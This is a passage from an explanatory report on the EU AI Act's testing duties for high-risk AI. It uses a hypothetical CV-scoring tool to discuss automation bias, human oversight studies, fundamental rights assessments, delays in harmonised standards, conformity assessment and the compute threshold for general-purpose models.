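When a tool scores CVs for recruiters, they may correct its mistakes, copy them or add new ones, so testing the tool by itself cannot show how many qualified applicants will be rejected.

### Three things a test can measure

A test can measure the system alone, the system together with the person using it, or the effect on the people it judges.

| What the test measures | Example for the CV tool | Do the Act's testing clauses cover it? |
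|---|---|---|
| The system alone | How many qualified applicants get a score below the cut-off | Yes, under Articles 9 and 15 |
| The system with a person using it | How many qualified applicants recruiters reject after seeing the scores | Not expressly, though Articles 9 and 14 together may |
| The effect on the people it judges | Whether rejected applicants stay unemployed longer or stop applying | No |

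The metrics and thresholds in Article 9(8) apply to tests of the system, and a provider can meet them without involving any recruiters. Article 9(2) requires the German company to assess the risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, but the company can do much of this through written analysis. Long-term effects on applicants appear only after release.

### Must human oversight be shown to work?

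The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to adopt. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's recommendations.

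Article 14 does not mention trials with real users. On a literal reading, the German company could meet the requirement on automation bias by printing a warning above the ranked list, and the requirement on overriding by adding a button marked "ignore score", even if no recruiter ever pressed it.

Article 9(6) makes this reading harder to defend, because the tests it requires must also cover Article 14 and the choice of risk management measures. If the provider relies on recruiters to catch wrongful rejections, their review is one of those measures, and the provider cannot know whether it works without watching recruiters do it. A provider could object that Article 14 only requires a system that people *can* oversee, and that the employer chooses and trains the recruiters. That objection is fair when the employer is careless, but a provider that calls its remaining risk acceptable because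 a human checks every result has no evidence for that claim unless it has observed those checks.

Some critics wanted the Act to explicitly require tests of human oversight. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece on the proposed Act, begins with the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to stop paying attention, and alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argued that nobody should rely on oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm, but the final Act contains no such rule.

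For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The requirement does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if both miss the same ones because they trust the system, the figure could be close to 20%. The provider would have to test pairs of real users to find the actual rate.

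### What happens when people use the system

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public to identify what was wrong in medical scenarios and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Tests in which a chatbot played the patient did not predict this failure, so a provider cannot safely use them in place of tests with real users. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

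People can also do much better with a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students may know better than the public what to tell a model and which of its answers to doubt, although the two trials differed in many other ways.

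In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 hiring scenarios covering 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. The researchers matched the main candidates' work histories for quality and signalled race through names and membership of student and ethnic associations.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The moderately biased recommendations matched preferences measured in real language models, while the severely biased ones favoured one group every time. Previous hiring experience did not seem to protect participants from this influence. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes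 followed them.

The candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. Someone choosing between similar CVs in four minutes may reasonably use a recommendation to break the tie. The experiment therefore shows that an AI's bias can carry over into a human reviewer's choices, but not that the reviewer would reject a clearly better candidate. All the candidates had male names, and the racial categories were American.

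In one experiment, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They followed the advice in about 55% of cases, whichever AI gave it. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The reviewers followed the AI's advice 55% of the time, so they did not defer to it blindly. But human review protects applicants only if reviewers reject bad advice more often than good advice, and these reviewers did not. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions more than human review did, but it did not reduce bias based on nationality.

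### Testing recruiters with planted mistakes

The German company could measure automation bias before release without involving any current applicants. Suppose it asks 40 Spanish-speaking recruiters to assess the same 100 old applications. Half see the tool's scores and half do not. The company has deliberately given five qualified applicants a score that is far too low. These are invented results:

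| Qualified applicants | Rejected by recruiters without scores | Rejected by recruiters with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a correct score | 12% | 5% |
| Those with a wrongly low score | 12% | 45% |

The scores help recruiters when they are right and mislead them when they are wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the tool makes this mistake. If e is the share of qualified applicants who get a wrongly low score, the recruiters and the tool together reject this share of qualified applicants:

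45% × e + 5% × (1 − e)

If the tool makes this mistake for 4% of qualified applicants, the combined rate is 6.6%. This exceeds the company's 5% limit, even though the tool alone meets it, but is still below the 12% that recruiters reject without scores. Recruiters reject the same share with or without the tool when e is 17.5%. In the three-market example, the tool wrongly rejected 30% of qualified Spaniards. At that rate, recruiters using the tool would reject 17%, so the employer would wrongly reject fewer qualified applicants without it.

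The company should therefore decide in advance whether recruiters using the tool must meet the same limit as the tool alone or only do better than unaided recruiters. Employers may prefer the second, easier standard, but it could allow a tool that improves the average result while harming one group.

At five minutes per application and €50 an hour, the experiment would cost about €16,700 for one language. This is a lot for a small company, though less than the estimated €57,500 for labelling test CVs. The recruiters would also know they were in a test and might read more carefully than they would at work, so the real figure for wrongly low scores could be worse than 45%. Twenty recruiters judging five planted mistakes each provide less evidence than 100 independent judgements, because one careless recruiter can account for several errors.

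If recruiters review only the cases that the tool marks as uncertain, the company also has to test the rule that selects them. Yorke tested one such rule on the eight GPT-4o set-ups described earlier by flagging every answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the set-ups were almost equally accurate. With 1,000 applications, a recruiter would have to read about nine in one set-up and 410 in another. Part of the difference probably comes from how Yorke extracted the scores, since some set-ups produced text before the final answer. No human reviewed the flagged answers, so the experiment measures the workload but not whether reviewers would have caught mistakes.

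### Can a metric settle a question of rights?

Even a careful test with recruiters produces rates, and many lawyers doubt that rates can show whether a system respects fundamental rights.

Fundamental rights belong to each person, so if an AI tool marks down one applicant because of her religion, a low error rate for everyone else does not make that lawful. A 5% limit on wrongful rejections is a quality standard and does not permit a company to discriminate against one applicant in twenty.

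Interference with many rights is allowed if it is justified. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, defines a violation as an unjustified interference, which is for courts to establish. For example, an employer may need an applicant's phone number to arrange an interview, but not after their contact ends. A test can count how many numbers an AI system stores, but it cannot determine whether storing them is necessary, or whether the benefits justify the intrusion when a method without AI might be enough.

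The answer also depends on how the deployer uses the system. One employer might use the CV tool to decide which applications to read first, and another to decide which to ignore. The scores and error rates could be identical, but the second use affects applicants far more. FRA notes that providers may not be able to foresee every way deployers will use a system, while deployers may not know how the provider built it. Punzi and colleagues observe that some features of traditional product safety law are hard to reconcile with protecting fundamental rights.

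Error rates by group are evidence of discrimination. Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice that puts one protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless there is an objective justification. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 4% of qualified men. These figures can help a rejected woman establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut, though they do not decide the case on their own. Without them, she may never learn that other women had the same problem.

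The findings of a bias test still depend heavily on the metric, and one deployer of a hiring system told FRA that ten different metrics could give ten different results. CVs often do not state ethnicity, so one provider FRA interviewed uses nationality to test for ethnic bias, though it admits this is a poor substitute. Another interviewee, an expert, checks for indirect clues to gender by trying to predict it from the rest of a candidate's profile. If the prediction works, the tool could still treat women differently after the provider has removed every direct reference to gender. Correcting one bias can also increase another, particularly for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups.

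A bad result can therefore be strong evidence against a tool, but a good one rules out only the problem the company measured, and providers may not look for many others. FRA's researchers conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, focusing on systems in five EU countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most concentrated on data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks, and some looked for bias. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the right to engage in work, although hiring software can affect it. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the duties applied, so practice may have improved.

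### Rights in the draft risk management standard

*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, applies the same method to health, safety and fundamental rights. It describes risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

The draft deals with fundamental rights separately in Annex C, which is about five pages long. The free sample includes only the annex's headings, which cover "variation in fundamental rights protection" and how to establish "risk acceptability criteria for fundamental rights interferences". The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

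The second heading implies that some interferences are acceptable, which is consistent with the law because many rights have justified limits. But the provider would set the criteria and then judge its own product against them. For the CV tool, the company might decide that a certain disadvantage to people with long career gaps was acceptable, and no court or applicant could object before release. Guidance on how to justify such a decision would help, though an annex without requirements cannot make a provider follow it.

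The draft also mentions a usability study, which would cover experiments with recruiters, as an optional part of testing in real-world conditions.

### The deployer's impact assessment

Because the risks to fundamental rights depend heavily on how a deployer uses a system, Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most Annex III systems they use. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

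| Deployer and use | Is an assessment required? |
|---|---|
| A warehouse operator in Zaragoza ranks job applicants | No |
| A city government ranks job applicants | Yes |
| A private hospital ranks applicants for nursing jobs | Probably |
| An insurer in Kraków ranks job applicants | No |
| The same insurer sets the price of life insurance | Yes |

Most of the German company's customers are private employers and would not have to do an assessment, which leaves a large gap for hiring.

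The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it if the relevant facts change. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. This duty is in the postponed part of the Act, so it starts on 2 December 2027.

The fundamental rights impact assessment describes how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system. It identifies the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and how people will oversee the system. It also covers what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard questionnaire, which the AI Office must design.

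Article 27 does not require the deployer to test the system on any data, and the provider has already released the system or is about to supply it for first use. A city government could complete the questionnaire using the provider's figures without seeing the tool score a CV. The city government must notify the authority of the results but does not need its approval.

The assessment can still reveal missing tests. If the city expects many Romanian applicants but the instructions give no test results for Romanian school certificates, the city could ask the German company for results or try the tool on old applications. But Article 27 does not require the company to run new tests. Punzi and colleagues warn that if the provider cannot get enough information about the language model inside its tool, the deployer may struggle to oversee the tool too.

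### Do affected people have a say in the tests?

The Act does not require providers to consult affected people when they design their tests. Applicants may have to consent before taking part in a real-world trial, but this does not let them choose what the trial measures. Recital 96 says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in their impact assessments. This consultation is optional and comes too late to influence the provider's original tests.

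FRA considers it crucial to consult both affected people and experts. In its own research, which used small focus groups and interviews, six members of the public discussed software that estimates whether a complaint to the police is false. Several worried about bias, but the main risk they saw was a lack of transparency about how the police used the system. A provider that measured only error rates would not have addressed that concern.

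The German company could consult people while their answers can still change the test. It might ask organisations for older, disabled or migrant workers which groups to include, what makes an applicant "qualified" and how many wrongful rejections are tolerable. People returning to work after an illness might suggest testing identical CVs with and without a two-year gap, a comparison an engineer could easily overlook. A firm with sixty employees cannot consult every group, and no organisation speaks for all its members. But a few paid meetings before the company sets its thresholds would cost little compared with the tests.

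Civil society groups and human rights institutions are trying to make the deployer's assessment more useful. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities and divides the assessment into five phases. ECNL is a European organisation that promotes civic freedoms. The Danish institute is also an equality body, a public institution that helps people who face discrimination.

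As FRA explains, Article 77 lets equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation they need for their work. In some situations, they can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. A Spanish equality body could use this power if it suspected that the CV tool penalised career gaps, but the Act gives it no role in planning the German company's pre-release tests.

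FRA wants governments to give these bodies enough money, staff and technical expertise to check providers' self-assessments. It also calls for public investment in bias testing and in research on which safeguards work. Its interviewees relied heavily on human oversight, and in most cases it was unclear whether anyone had tested how well their safeguards worked.

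## Who sets the standards and checks the tests

So far, the German company has chosen its own metrics, 5% limit and list of CV formats to test. European standards should eventually guide these choices, and for some systems an outside body must check the results before release.

### How a standard turns a duty into a procedure

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but an engineer cannot test for that without more detail. Since the 1980s, EU product law has left such detail to harmonised standards, which committees of experts write at the Commission's request. A standard could, for example, require providers to set an error limit in advance, test a minimum number of cases in each language and report the confidence interval. An inspector could then check each step.

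The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC develop standards for the AI Act through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission's request covers ten subjects, according to the Joint Research Centre. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness, human oversight and conformity assessment among them. National standards bodies collect public comments on each draft, labelled "prEN", and normally vote on it before it becomes a final "EN". The Commission can then cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that links its clauses to the legal requirements.

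Under Article 40(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it conforms to a cited standard, to the extent that the standard covers them. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. An authority can still challenge a company that followed the standard, though it would need evidence that the system does not meet the requirements. If suitable standards do not exist, the Commission may write "common specifications" with a similar legal effect.

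### What exists so far

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too. The Joint Research Centre had reported in 2024 that the experts often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on shortcuts to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

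According to the European Parliament, only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready by October 2026. The Parliament dates the standard's publication to October, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, already listed it as published in July. The table shows the main standards that affect testing.

| Standard | Subject | Main article | Status in autumn 2026 |
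|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy | 12 to 15 | In development, in separate parts |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |
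| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

EN 18286 will help the German company only a little with its tests, because it covers how a company organises its work and sets no limit on how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may reject.

The legal effect of EN 18286 is also uncertain. It creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Even then, it might create none for the duty to have a quality management system, because that duty is in Article 17 and Article 40(1), read literally, covers only the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. However, a sentence that the Omnibus added to Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both groups of articles, which suggests that the legislators did not intend this gap.

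Standards bodies also have more work, because the Commission must now request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and their sector's product law. The Omnibus also confirmed that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

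In the meantime, the company can use international standards. Portail Qualité lists published standards on data quality, unwanted bias and the robustness of neural networks, and a series on testing AI is in development. These may contain useful methods, but following them creates no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the Commission cites a European version.

### The draft on risk management

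The most important draft for testing is prEN 18228, because it covers Article 9, which contains both the duty to manage risks and the duty to test. The May 2026 version from CEN-CENELEC has about 70 pages, and the testing chapter takes up about three. That chapter covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and how to monitor and report on tests.

The draft's definitions support testing in varied contexts. According to one note, performance depends on the context of use, and different conditions can produce significantly different results. According to another, foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional and includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users. For the CV tool, that would cover a recruiter who skips the bottom half of the list, whether by habit or to save time.

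The draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable level, as the section on fundamental rights explained. Suppose the German company accepts wrongful rejections of up to 5% and a competitor accepts 20%. If both write down objective reasons, plan their tests and report the results, both might be able to claim the presumption of conformity with Article 9. An inspector could easily check whether the competitor had followed the procedure, but not whether 20% was too high.

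The draft does contain one argument against the competitor. Providers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when deciding whether a system is suitable for release. If most hiring tools wrongly rejected about 5% of qualified applicants, a provider would have trouble justifying a rate of 20%. But the authority would need comparable figures from other tools, which may be hard to get because the Act lets each provider choose its own metrics.

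The draft also allows other standards to require specific methods for particular systems, so figures for hiring systems could appear in a sector standard of the kind Tamponi and colleagues want. Without such a standard, prEN 18228 will mostly standardise how the company documents its decision.

### The missing standard on accuracy and robustness

CEN and CENELEC have also reorganised prEN 18229. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité shows two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The comment period on the second part closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. By July, Portail Qualité listed separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, and none for accuracy or robustness.

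A new project on accuracy, now Part 4, began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says this part will contain requirements and guidance and will not be sector-specific. Robustness does not seem to have its own part. A second DIN project page with the same title still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency, and the draft is dated January 2027. The May draft of prEN 18228 also still refers to the old combined Part 1.

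The accuracy project started more than three years after the Commission's request and only 16 months before the testing duty applies to hiring tools. In those 16 months, the experts must write a draft, collect comments and publish the result, and the Commission must decide whether to cite it. The German company should probably plan its 2027 tests without a harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness.

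### Do companies write their own rules?

Critics of European standard-setting argue that industry dominates it. Taking part requires months of expert time, which a large company can pay for more easily than a charity or a firm with sixty employees. The people who attend the meetings help decide what the standard counts as an adequate test. Providers would benefit from a standard that required a test report but no particular result, and their staff on the committee can argue for one.

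There is evidence of conflict over who takes part in writing the standards. In a case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts in JTC 21 are. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Neither the case nor Smith's account shows that companies have weakened a particular test.

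CEN-CENELEC replies that JTC 21 has the widest range of participants in the history of European AI standards, including small companies, academics and NGOs. JTC 21 also has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication that encourages more groups to take part. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and JTC 21 invited public authorities to join their national committees in a presentation to the Council of the EU. The Commission monitors the drafting and can refuse to cite a poor standard.

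Companies also have knowledge that a committee needs, such as how long a test takes and which data exist. A standard written by people who have never built a hiring tool might require tests that nobody could run. But a long list of participants does not show how much influence each one has, and an open enquiry mainly helps those who can spare someone to read a technical draft.

The October 2025 shortcuts make this problem worse. When a draft skips the formal vote, the experts don't address comments from the enquiry until the standard's next version. Suppose an organisation for disabled workers pointed out that a draft ignored applicants who cannot use a scanner. If the draft passed anyway, providers could follow the flawed version until it was corrected, and could claim the presumption of conformity once the Commission had cited it. CEN-CENELEC calls the measure exceptional and temporary.

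### Who assesses which system

Standards also help determine who checks a system before release. The rules are in Article 43 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, and in the Omnibus, which rewrote the article's paragraph on products.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before release? |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
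| Biometrics, if standards and specifications are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the sector's law requires |
| Products in Section B, such as cars | The Act has no procedure, so only the sector's law applies |

For the CV tool, the company follows the *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and checks that the development process and monitoring match the documentation. None of these steps requires a new test, so the quality of the assessment depends on the tests the company has already run.

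The delay in the standards leaves providers without agreed test methods and requires some of them to use an outside assessor. Until the Commission cites standards or adopts common specifications for the requirements, every provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as one for face recognition, must use a notified body. A hiring tool never needs one, even if its provider applies no standards.

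Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, if the sector's law does not require an outside assessment, a manufacturer need not choose one just because its product contains such AI.

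Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, compared the procedures in all the Section A laws. They found a gap that stems from the definition of high-risk. AI in a product is high-risk under this route only if the product's own law requires outside assessment, and those laws were not written with AI in mind. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment. A custom-made program whose advice could lead to a patient's death may therefore be exempt from the Act's testing duties, although an equivalent mass-produced program would not be.

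Jacobs and colleagues also criticised several product procedures for not requiring audits of the manufacturer's quality management. In July 2026, the month their article appeared, the Omnibus largely closed this gap by adding a quality management assessment for high-risk AI in Section A products, but the gap in the definition remains. The four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of outside assessors, so they may be inclined to favour outside assessment. However, anyone can check the custom-made device example in the text of the law.

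### When a notified body runs its own tests

Suppose a company sells face recognition software for spotting banned fans at football stadiums. It has tested the software only in daylight, though many matches are in the evening. Because there are no harmonised standards to follow, the company must apply to a notified body of its choice. It must also declare that it has not made the same application to another body, which stops it from approaching several at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

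The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what the notified body can do:

- It examines the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
- It can demand more evidence or more tests, such as a test under floodlights.
- If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
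- If all other reasonable ways of checking have failed, it can request access to the trained model and its parameters.

After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management and may run more tests on the system. If it refuses a certificate because the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

The notified body must run its own tests only when it finds the provider's tests inadequate. If it accepted the provider's results from daylight tests, it would not have to test the camera on a floodlit crowd. Annex VII does not define "adequate", so until standards exist, the range of contexts tested depends largely on the assessor's judgement. Still, someone outside the company has to check whether the tests match the intended purpose, which is not required for a hiring tool.

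The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for use by the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires member states to give this role for police and border systems to their data protection authority or an equally independent one. The European Data Protection Supervisor has the role for EU institutions.

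Too few notified bodies may be ready in time. Those that already work under a law listed in Section A of Annex I can assess AI in products covered by that law if the authorities have checked their competence and independence. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### What the AI Office may test

The AI Office alone supervises the AI systems that may enter its EU-level sandbox, such as those built on their provider's own general-purpose model. Article 75(1e), which the Omnibus added, also makes the Office responsible for testing and assessing these systems before release, but only if they are high-risk and Article 43 requires an outside assessment.

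In practice, this mainly means biometric systems. If OpenAI built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but OpenAI alone would assess it, just as the German company does. The Commission must delegate the biometric tests to notified bodies rather than have the AI Office run them. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf and charge the provider directly. The Commission can withdraw the task from a notified body that does it badly.

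The AI Office has more direct powers when it investigates one of these systems. It can order the provider to give access to the system, explain it and keep data. It can also inspect the provider's premises in the EU and appoint outside experts. The Commission's checks on the models themselves follow other rules.

### What authorities can demand after release

A national market surveillance authority would normally be the first outsider to see the German company's tests. Article 74 gives it full access to whatever documentation and training, validation and testing data it needs for its work. In the three-market example, it could examine the Spanish CVs and see that there were only 40.

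The authority can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the company's data and documentation have proved insufficient. It must keep what it learns confidential, which protects the company's trade secrets but means applicants may not find out what the authority saw.

General EU rules on market surveillance also let authorities obtain products under a false identity and examine them. A Spanish authority could pose as an employer, subscribe to the CV tool and submit 1,000 CVs with and without career gaps. This would show how the tool treats people, and the authority would not have to rely on the company's figures. If a type of system appeared to present a serious risk in several countries, their authorities could also propose a joint investigation.

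Under the Omnibus, equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights now request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if necessary. A Spanish equality body therefore has a single office to approach, but depends on how quickly that office works.

Many authorities will lack the equipment and expertise to test AI systems. Article 84, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". These structures can test products for the authorities and develop new methods of analysis. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 84*, they must also give independent technical or scientific advice at the request of the Commission, national authorities or the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The article doesn't name an institution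 or set a deadline for designating one, and it is unclear whether the Commission has done so yet. Countries with few AI experts would benefit most, because their authorities could send a suspicious hiring tool, for example, to a shared laboratory.

### The case against self-assessment

The argument against letting providers assess their own systems starts with their interest in the result. The German company earns nothing from its tool until the tool passes, and its own employees judge the tests. Even if they are honest, they may prefer the metric that lets them finish on time.

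The fines do not fully offset this interest. By skipping the labelling of test CVs, the company would save about €57,500. Its maximum fine is €600,000, so for a company that cared only about this saving and the fine, cheating would pay if the chance of detection were below about 10%:

€57,500 ÷ €600,000 ≈ 9.6%

For a start-up with a turnover of €300,000, the maximum fine is only €9,000, so skipping the labelling would be cheaper even if the company were certain to be caught. An authority can also order a tool off the market, which would hurt either company much more, but that too depends on somebody discovering the problem.

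Secrecy makes people less likely to discover faults, because employers do not automatically receive the test reports. Rejected applicants receive no test results and cannot tell a wrongful rejection from an ordinary one. People quickly notice when a lift gets stuck, but a hiring tool could reject qualified Spaniards for years without anyone seeing the pattern.

Outside testers are also scarce, since no outside body has to examine a hiring tool before release. Outsiders could buy access and test the tool, but they would not know for which groups the company had already found problems. These are good reasons to think that some providers will release poorly tested tools without anyone noticing for a long time.

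### The defence of self-assessment

Self-assessment is a normal part of EU product law. The general framework has eight types of procedure, labelled A to H, and some involve no outside body. The procedure is meant to match the risk, so that the manufacturer of a simple product does not pay for checks designed for a dangerous one. Providers also know their systems better than an outside assessor does, and they remain legally responsible whoever carries out the assessment.

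An outside assessor may have a conflict of interest too. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the reliance on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A notified body that fails too many systems may lose customers. Independence rules and accreditation reduce this risk, but the notified body still depends on providers for business.

Outside assessment would also cost small companies a larger share of their turnover. If an assessor spent 20 days on the CV tool at an assumed €1,500 a day, the bill would be €30,000, which is 0.15% of the German company's turnover but 10% of the start-up's. If every Annex III system needed an outside assessment, the few qualified assessors would also have long waiting lists, which could delay useful corrections to existing tools.

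These are good reasons not to send every hiring tool to a notified body. The comparison with other products is less convincing, because the AI Act lets biometric providers assess themselves only if they apply agreed standards, and it sets a similar condition for some manufacturers. Article 43(2) sets no such condition for hiring tools, so the company may assess itself without applying any standard, on a question that its engineers and its customers might answer differently.

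A cheaper remedy would be to publish a short summary of the tests, with the error rate and number of applicants for each country. Employers, researchers and equality bodies could then question a figure based on only 40 Spanish applicants without seeing trade secrets. Authorities could add random checks, which would raise every company's chance of detection while burdening only a few at a time.

### Does the Act demand too much?

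Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act over-regulates AI and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. In Raposo's view, the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time without fixing the underlying problem.

The costs in the earlier examples partly support Raposo. Labelling CVs for three markets would cost about €57,500, and an experiment with recruiters in three languages about €50,000 more. The total of €107,500, which excludes buying CVs and writing documentation, is about 0.5% of the German company's turnover but 36% of the start-up's. The Act does not expressly require the recruiter experiment, but even without it, a start-up might reasonably give up, or sell in only one country.

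"Cosmetic" seems too strong, however. The Omnibus gave smaller companies simpler documentation and lower fines, and it relaxed the registration of exempt systems, but it left the testing duties almost unchanged. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the tests prevent. The harm from an untested tool falls mainly on applicants, such as the 600 qualified Spaniards a year in the earlier example.

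Raposo's complaint is compatible with Nessler and colleagues' objection to heavy documentation duties without any minimum level of quality. A clear standard for hiring tools would help with both problems, since small companies would spend less time working out what the law requires and weak tests would be easier to spot.

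## General-purpose models, which have no single context

The German company could work out its test contexts, two kinds of job in three countries, from the CV tool's intended purpose. The maker of the language model inside the tool cannot draw up such a list. Even a rough list covering 50 occupations, ten tasks in each and the EU's 24 official languages would have 12,000 entries. At 460 cases per entry, the number the German company needed for one market, the maker would have to collect about 5.5 million cases. Users would still find uses that were not on the list.

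The provider of a hiring tool tests how well the tool does its intended job. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, so under Article 55 the provider of a highly capable one starts from severe harms, such as a biological attack, and tests whether the model could help cause them.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Under the Act's definition, which accompanies *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models,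 so the threshold rises as the technology improves.

Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to one that does. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Developers often estimate this figure with a simple formula:

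training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text used for training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

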